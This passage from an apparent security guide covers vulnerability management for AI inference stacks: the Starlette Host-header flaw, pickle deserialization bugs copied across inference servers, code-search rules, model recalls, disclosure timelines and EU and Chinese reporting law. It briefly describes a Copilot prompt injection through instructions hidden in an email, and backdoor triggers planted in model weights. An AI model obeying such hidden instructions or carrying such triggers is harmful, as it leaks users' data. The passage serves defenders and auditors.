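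4. **Remove the old images.** Otherwise an engineer who undoes a bad update could bring the flaw back.

An upgrade ticket marked "done" doesn't prove closure. The company should attach the following evidence to the entry:

- The query returns nothing, and no running container has an old digest.
- Each running service reports Starlette 1.0.1 or later when an engineer asks the program itself for the version.
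- A request for a protected page with the Host header `foo?` fails when sent directly to the service, without the filtering proxy in between. The same request should succeed on an isolated copy of the old image, which shows that the test works.
- Someone has looked for earlier break-ins, starting from 1 May, when the vulnerable system went live. SecWest's *BadHost* (2026) recommends searching for Host headers that contain `/`, `?`, `#`, `\` or `@`, which legitimate clients don't send.
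- The company has replaced any gateway keys that someone created during that time.

If the company's logs did not record Host headers, the company can't rule out an earlier attack. It should then note this in the entry and replace all the gateway's keys.

### ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread under many names

The query worked because Starlette keeps its name wherever a program installs it. But when developers copy a few lines of faulty code into their own project, the bill of materials lists only the project's name.

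In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. The framework unsafely used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs.

1. The server opened a ZeroMQ connection point that other machines could reach without a password.
2. For each message, it called `recv_pyobj()`, a convenience function that passes the message to pickle.
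3. Pickle carried out the instructions in the message, just as it does when a program loads a malicious model file.

Anyone who could connect to the inference server could run code on it. Oligo then found almost the same vulnerable code in five other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE number | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
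| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Had not fixed it when Oligo published |
| SGLang | None in Oligo's account | Made incomplete fixes |

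SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Max Server borrowed from both projects. The evidence of copying is weaker for TensorRT-LLM. Oligo shows a nearly identical pattern there but no such note, so the TensorRT-LLM developers may have made the same mistake independently.

Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News describes it as avoided, because the old engine still contained the faulty code. An operator who switched back to that engine would have reintroduced the flaw without changing the version number.

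An operator who searched for Meta's package or CVE number would have found none of the other five projects. Oligo's account lists no CVE number for two of them, so a scanner could not have reported them.

SGLang also shows how the same mistake can return after a fix. In March 2026, Orca Security described two more places where SGLang passed network messages to pickle, and counted over 20 uses of pickle's loading function in SGLang's code. Version 0.5.10 fixed both, according to CERT/CC. In May, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported two more flaws of this type, and in July, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle by then, but had left it on by default.

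Each flaw affects only servers that use a particular optional feature, but a company that upgraded to 0.5.10 and correctly closed the March entries could still be open to the same kind of attack through another feature. The records can also contain errors. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) lists 0.5.10, the fixed version, as the affected one. A scanner that relied on this record would flag the repaired server and pass one running the vulnerable 0.5.9.

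### Searching for the pattern instead of the name

One partial remedy is to search the vulnerability records by type of weakness. CVE records use a shared list of these types, in which CWE-502 means that a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories related to language-model packages and found this type 22 times. The paper found no new kind of programming flaw specific to language models, which helps defenders because existing search tools already cover the common types.

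Records still omit flaws that nobody has reported, so the company also has to look for them in the code it runs. Python packages usually include their source, which makes this practical.

1. Unpack each image and search its Python files for `recv_pyobj`, `pickle.loads` and `dill.loads`. The last belongs to a library similar to pickle, and one of SGLang's May flaws used it.
2. For each result, find out where the data comes from. Pickle is much less dangerous when a program reads back a file that only it can write.
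3. If the data comes from a network, check who can connect. An address of `tcp://*` or `0.0.0.0` accepts connections through every network interface.
4. Check whether the program verifies the sender before it calls pickle. A check afterwards is too late.

Semgrep and CodeQL automate much of this. A Semgrep rule describes the structure of the faulty code, so it still matches if a developer has renamed the variables. CodeQL can also follow data from a network connection to a dangerous function. X41 D-Sec published rules for both tools to find code that relies on Starlette's reconstructed path. A company can run these rules on its in-house code too.

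Rules of this kind miss code that someone has substantially rewritten. Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, search by similarity instead. Their tool turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. It compares a candidate *c* with a known vulnerable function *v* and its repaired version *r*, and keeps the candidate if

sim(*c*, *v*) > *t* and sim(*c*, *v*) ≥ sim(*c*, *r*),

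where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and *t* is a fixed threshold. The second condition discards copies that look more like the repaired code. A language model then judges whether each remaining candidate still has the flaw.

The team proposed repairs for 400 suspected copies in 284 popular projects. By June 2025, maintainers had accepted 75, and 15 of the flaws had received CVE numbers. Maintainers may ignore a correct report or take months to answer it, so the 19% acceptance rate doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. The tests covered C, C++ and Java, so they don't show how well the method would work on Python inference servers.

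For each dangerous pattern, the company should record the search rule, the related CVE numbers and the date of the last search. It should run each rule on every new image, even if the supplier claims to have fixed the flaw.

### Flaws in models, and how a recall would work

Copied models are even harder to trace than copied code, because fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves no line of code to search for.

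The CVE system covers some AI flaws. A bug in a program that loads or serves a model qualifies like any other software bug, and a flaw in how a product uses its model can qualify too. For example, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a weakness in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data through instructions hidden in an email. It is less clear whether flaws in a model's weights qualify. A planted trigger that makes a model leak data could meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, but a biased or inaccurate answer usually would not.

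Other registries cover parts of what is left.

| Registry | What it records | Use to an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's Insights DB | Hugging Face models with unsafe files, suspicious structures or dangerous operations | Check a model by name |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Weaknesses in models and AI systems, including bias and poor reliability | Find known weaknesses to test for |
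| AI Incident Database | Harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use | Learn how similar systems have failed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Plan tests and defences |

None of them gives each model flaw one widely used number and an exact range of affected versions, as the CVE list does for software. An operator can't expect a complete answer from automatically matching a bill of materials against them.

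Suppose investigators found a backdoor in one release of an open-weight model. A recall would have to go through these steps.

1. The publisher identifies the bad release by its commit hash and the hash of each file.
2. Hugging Face searches for models whose `base_model` tag names the bad one, then for models derived from those, until it finds no more. Nguyen and colleagues used the same tags to trace the derivatives of flagged models.
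3. It puts a warning on every page it finds and notifies the owners.
4. Operators search their bills of materials for the file hashes and for the model's name in the ancestry field.
5. The owner of each derivative tests it for the backdoor, and either withdraws it or repeats the fine-tuning on a clean base model.

The second step would miss many copies. Uploaders write the tags themselves and can leave them out. The tags also name a model without its exact revision, so nobody could tell which derivatives came from the bad release. Private copies don't appear in any search, and a quantised copy has different hashes from the original. Cesarano and Monperrus add that in-toto and SLSA can't represent a model that has several parents in different organisations.

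The last step also takes much more work than a software update. An operator can replace a faulty library with a fixed version, but a fine-tuned model's weights are derived from its base model, so if the base model is faulty, the fine-tuned model needs to be trained again. If the example company ever fine-tunes Qwen-7B, it should record the base model's commit hash and keep the fine-tuning data and settings so that it can repeat the training.

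### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix before publishing. For Starlette, 107 days passed between the first contact and the advisory. The maintainer proposed a patch on 1 March but did not release it until 21 May, 81 days later.

Publication also informs attackers, which is a reason to delay it. OSTIF notes that if Starlette's maintainer had not fixed the flaw, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves one by one. But a long delay is risky because other people may find the same flaw. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, the researcher nic-lovin describes independently reporting the Starlette flaw in February, at about the same time as X41 D-Sec. Three parties separately reported the vLLM flaw in PYSEC-2026-567. When honest researchers duplicate each other's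 work this often, a finder can't assume that attackers are unaware of a flaw.

Maintainers sometimes don't respond to vulnerability reports. Orca Security reported flaws it had found in SGLang on 4 February 2026 and brought in CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers directly, asked CISA for help and drafted a patch, but got no reply. It disclosed the flaws publicly on 12 March, with no official fix available, and advised operators to restrict network access. By 7 April it had reported that version 0.5.10 fixed the flaws. Publication may have hastened the fix, though the dates alone don't prove it.

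If the example company finds a flaw in a component, it should report the flaw through the project's private channel and propose a date for publishing it. If nobody replies within two weeks, it should take the case to CERT/CC. It can protect its own servers in the meantime. It should also check whether other projects contain the same code, since their maintainers need time to prepare too.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

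AI is increasing the number of flaws people find, while attackers leave less time to fix them. According to Inside Privacy, CISA cited both problems when it issued its June directive.

Often only a few people do the repairs. OSTIF says Starlette's maintainer handled BadHost alongside many other security reports, and that every open-source project faces the same problem in 2026.

An operator can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it starts with no open defects, confirms 40 a month and fixes 30, it will have 60 open after six months. At 30 fixes a month, a new defect at the end of that queue would wait two months.

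| Change from that starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| No change for another six months | 120 open |
| 45 fixes a month | The 60 clear in 12 months |
| 50 fixes a month | The 60 clear in six months |
| 80 confirmed and 60 fixed a month | 180 open after six months |

The last row shows that if AI doubles the speed of both discovery and repair, the backlog grows twice as fast, so speeding them up equally isn't enough.

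AI-assisted patching could narrow the gap if it speeds up repair more than discovery. The 75 accepted changes from Bui and colleagues are encouraging because their system generated the repairs automatically and checked for flaws with a language model from 2025, and much stronger models are now available. Finding a flaw also gives an AI system information about what triggers it and why, which can help with the repair. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes AI agents that pass this information from detection to repair.

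Getting a patch released often takes longer than writing it. Starlette's patch existed for 81 days before its release, and SGLang's maintainers ignored CERT/CC's messages and left its draft patch unmerged. More patches would not have helped in either case unless someone had reviewed, tested and released them. A patch can also look complete when it isn't. CERT/CC's draft for SGLang replaced pickle with msgpack but fell back to pickle whenever msgpack could not read a message, so an attacker could reach pickle by sending a message that msgpack would reject. The draft was still useful because it also blocked connections from other machines.

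AI can therefore help most with the work surrounding the patch. It can write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, check that the rest of the program still works, and look for the same mistake elsewhere. A maintainer still has to approve the change, but can do so much faster with that evidence. Organisations that report AI-found flaws to volunteer projects should include a tested patch, and preferably offer money or staff time for the review.

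The example company doesn't write most of the patches it needs, so it can use AI to prepare upgrades, rebuild images and run the closure tests. It should count upgrades as well as defects, since one new LiteLLM release may close several entries. If four of its 40 monthly defects are urgent and it always repairs those first, they never wait behind the other 36. The company should therefore report the age of its oldest urgent defect each month as well as the size of the backlog. If the backlog still keeps growing, it should remove components it doesn't need from the image so that it no longer has to fix them.

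## Judging whether the checks were done

An auditor, buyer or regulator usually sees a company's records before its machines. The records may show a complete bill of materials and a short backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities even if nobody has compared them with the servers for months. An outsider needs to know what the law requires of the company and how to test whether its records match the running system.

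### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Status | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product requirements | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers | Supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle new ones |
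| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, with start dates that legislators agreed to postpone | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Protect the system against attack, including poisoned data and models |
| China's vulnerability-reporting rules | Binding since 1 September 2021 | Providers of network products | Report flaws to the government within two days |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | AI developers, providers and users | Track and repair flaws in hardware and software |
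| US secure-software attestation | Binding only if a contract includes it | Suppliers to federal agencies | Confirm secure development practices |

The G7 minimum elements are voluntary, and CISA's BOD 26-04 binds federal agencies but not their suppliers.

### "Known exploitable" under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Annex I, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, whether or not anyone has done so. A deployment gate that checks only the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog therefore doesn't meet the rule.

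The Act doesn't define "known". Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports that the European Commission's draft guidance counted a flaw as known once it appeared in a prominent public database, such as the CVE list. Sorena AI adds that manufacturers must judge exploitability case by case and may take existing protective controls into account.

The example company deferred 92 findings without investigating them. A manufacturer could not safely do the same, because some of the 92 are probably real and all are publicly recorded. It would need a reason to treat each one as unexploitable, such as a call analysis or a control that blocks the attack.

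The Act is less strict about the bill of materials, which has to cover only top-level dependencies. The list for a product built on LiteLLM could therefore lawfully omit Starlette. But the European Union lets any buyer set stricter requirements for its own purchases, so buyers can ask for the full list that CISA and its partners now recommend.

Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation, including a risk assessment, for at least ten years and show it to the authorities on request. They have little detailed guidance on what counts as good evidence for AI software. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026 and contains only general principles. More than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

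### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. The Commission explained how this applies to software in guidance dated 27 July 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026) lists the guidance in the Official Journal of 17 November. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it. The table applies the Act to the example company, along with two law firms' summaries of the guidance, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and one by Addleshaw Goddard.

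| What the company does | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Runs its assistant only for its own staff | Not a manufacturer, because it supplies no product |
| Sells the assistant as software that customers install | Manufacturer of the whole product, including the open-source parts inside it |
| Sells access to the assistant through a web browser | Outside the Act, unless the service supports a product |
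| Sells an app that depends on a model it developed and hosts | Manufacturer of the app, with the hosted model counted as part of it |
| Sells an app that calls another firm's independently developed model | Manufacturer of the app, but the other firm's service is outside the Act |
| Substantially changes another firm's product and resells it | Manufacturer of at least the changed part |

The Act plainly covers an installable product that includes a model file. It is less clear whether the Act covers the file on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code and a safetensors file contains only numbers. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act and the AI Act fit together.

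Open-source projects have lighter duties or none. Someone who gives software away without making money from it isn't placing it on the market, and contributors who don't control a project's releases aren't responsible for it. A company or foundation that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward", which has fewer obligations. Orrick explains that a company with both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one and a manufacturer for the paid one.

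This leaves many components of an AI system without a legally responsible manufacturer. The Act instead requires companies that build these components into products to check the components with due diligence, report any vulnerability they find to the maintainer and share any fix they write. Under the guidance, companies don't have to report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, which should spare volunteers some duplicate reports.

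### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

A manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If the manufacturer never produces either, the 14-day period never starts, so an auditor should look for notifications that have stayed open for months.

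The duty covers products that were on sale before it began, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. It doesn't cover exploitation that the manufacturer knew about before 11 September 2026.

Official and legal summaries differ on when manufacturers must report flaws in third-party components. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance requires a report only if attackers have exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells manufacturers to report once they confirm that their product is affected. Under the first reading, a gateway vendor with a vulnerable version of Starlette but no sign of an attack on its gateway would not have to report BadHost; under the second, it might. The vendor should record which reading it followed and why.

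ENISA's reporting platform opened on time on 11 September, but with limited functions. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, the platform works only in English, has no interface for automated reports and doesn't yet accept voluntary reports. A manufacturer can submit up to 20 notifications before the national authority has verified its representative, so registration shouldn't delay an urgent warning.

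The platform's 72-hour counter was also unreliable because it set the due time 48 hours after the early warning, not 72 hours after the manufacturer became aware of the attack. If a manufacturer learned of an attack at 09:00 on Monday and sent its warning at 11:00, the counter would show the next notification as overdue from 11:00 on Wednesday, 22 hours before the legal deadline. If the manufacturer sent its warning six hours late, the counter would allow six hours too many.

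cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that, at launch, the platform didn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so an auditor should calculate the deadlines from the manufacturer's own records. Under the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain. The auditor needs the first alert, the assessment and the time of each, because the company could otherwise choose when the deadlines start running.

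ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* announces an upgrade on 4 November, with new documentation to follow. Outsiders can't yet judge how well manufacturers comply because ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028.

### The AI Act, China and the United States

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how it is used. The example company's assistant probably isn't high-risk when it answers staff questions, but it could be if it ranked job applicants.

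The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An auditor should confirm the dates in the current consolidated text. Separately, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have been legally required to secure their models and infrastructure since August 2025.

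A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act, but only if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A clean vulnerability scan doesn't demonstrate protection against model poisoning, so the auditor should ask which backdoor tests support the declaration.

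China's framework is broader but harder to audit. The 2024 version from TC260 advises developers to consider the security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track and promptly fix flaws in hardware and software. It describes supply-chain risk mainly as export restrictions cutting off chips and tools, rather than as tampering. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the 2025 revision, which adds five risk levels and guidance for each stage of a system's life.

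In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that the revision addresses flaws that spread from open models to their fine-tuned versions. It recommends only that developers strengthen their assessment of such flaws, which gives an auditor nothing to measure. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn parts of the framework into binding standards faster than the United States would.

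China's vulnerability-reporting rules are already binding. A provider that learns of a flaw in its network product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if no one has exploited it. The rules also restrict publication before a fix exists, and forbid passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. A company that sells in both China and the EU therefore needs two reporting procedures. Critics object that the Chinese rules give the state early knowledge of unfixed flaws.

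The US has loosened its requirements for suppliers. From 2022, federal policy required agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers confirming that they followed secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew this government-wide requirement in January 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides whether to ask for the form or a bill of materials, so a supplier's duties depend on its contracts. Federal law still requires makers of connected medical devices to give the regulator a software bill of materials when they apply for approval.

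### Five tests on the running system

The example company has few duties under these laws because it doesn't sell its system. A buyer, insurer or internal auditor may still want to know whether the checks were done. Each of the following tests compares a record with something the record's author can't easily change.

**Rebuilding the component list.** The auditor chooses a running host, reads the digest of its container image and uses a different tool to list the image's components. If the digest doesn't match the one on the filed list, the filed list describes another system. If it matches, the auditor compares the two lists. Suppose the filed list has 310 components, the new one has 322, and 298 appear in both. Twelve filed entries are missing from the new list and may be out of date. The 24 components found only in the new list are more serious, because the company's scans have probably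 never covered them. Both tools may miss vendored libraries, so the auditor should also search the image for library files.

**An auditor can plant a known flaw to test whether the company follows up on what its scanner reports.** The company's own test with planted components only shows whether the scanner reports them. The auditor adds an entry for a harmless package with a known vulnerability to one system's stored list, without anyone installing the package. Only one senior manager knows about the test. The auditor then measures how long it takes for a named engineer to receive the finding with a deadline. An engineer who investigates and replies that the package isn't on the server has passed. If the scanner reports the flaw the next morning but nobody has looked at it two weeks later, the company isn't following up on its scans.

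**The auditor should measure the days from KEV listing to verified fix.** The clock should start on the date in CISA's catalog, because a company that starts it when someone opens a ticket hides the time it took to notice. The measure should also include open cases. Suppose ten listings affected the company. It fixed seven in 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 9 days, and three remain open after more than a month. The company fixed four of the ten within three days and seven within 14. If it counted only closed cases, it could truthfully report an average repair time of four days, with every case fixed within 14. The auditor should also repeat the closure test on a few of the seven, since a team judged on speed may close tickets early.

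For each expired exception, the auditor checks whether the gate blocked the next release, who renewed the exception and how often. The list of exceptions should also match the scanner's list of ignored findings. An ignored finding with no exception on file is worse than an expired exception, because nobody has accepted responsibility for it.

**The model in service should match the approved one.** The auditor computes a SHA-256 hash of every model file on the server, including the configuration and prompt template, and compares the results with the approval record. The server program should also have started after those files last changed. Otherwise it may still be running an older model from memory, even if the files on disk match the record.

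### What a sample can prove

An auditor who can't check every host has to sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of a large fleet would fail a test. The chance that *n* randomly chosen hosts all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 hosts, this gives about 9.5%. In a fleet of 1,000, about 95 hosts could fail the test, and the auditor would still have a 5% chance of seeing 30 passes.

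| Hosts checked | Failures found | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The formula overstates the possible failure rate in a small fleet. If an auditor checks 30 of a company's 40 hosts and all 30 pass, they can conclude with the same confidence that at most two of the remaining ten would fail, which is 5% of the fleet. The example deployment has only a few servers, so the auditor should check them all.

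These figures also assume that the test never misses a failure. If it detects only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 30 clean results rises from 9.5% to about 11.9% (9.5% ÷ 0.8).

A poor choice of hosts is a bigger problem than a small sample. If the company picks the 30 hosts, the calculation is meaningless. If the auditor picks them at random from the company's inventory, hosts missing from the inventory can't be selected, and those are the most likely to have been neglected. Network records or cloud bills provide a more independent list.

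Thirty hosts may also provide less evidence than they seem to. If they all run the same container image, comparing its component list on each host tests only one image. Drivers, firmware and settings can differ between hosts, so 30 checks of those are closer to separate observations. The auditor should sample images when checking component lists, and hosts when checking drivers, firmware and settings.

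### Whether compliance rewards documents over safety

Many security engineers object that compliance work produces documents instead of safer systems. The Office of Management and Budget made a version of this argument when it withdrew the US attestation rule. A careless supplier can sign a form as easily as a careful one, and paperwork takes time that a small team could use for repairs.

The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 supports the objection. An auditor who read the project's release policy that September would have found approval rules, short-lived publishing credentials and signed images. These controls were real, but a master key that staff had exposed in May still worked, and only trying the key would have revealed this.

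The objection is strong against statements that nobody can check, but much less so against records that engineers need for their own work. When CISA listed BadHost, the example company could find its four affected images only because it had a bill of materials and a deployment record. A company that keeps such records can give an auditor the same files with little extra work, and the auditor can compare them with the machines.

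Binding rules are also useful because suppliers have little reason to volunteer unfavourable information. The value of these rules depends on how authorities and buyers enforce them. A buyer could shorten its security questionnaire and write the five tests into the contract, along with the right to choose the sample. Providers of hosted services will rarely let a customer onto their servers, but they may accept an independent auditor who runs the tests there and reports failures as well as passes.
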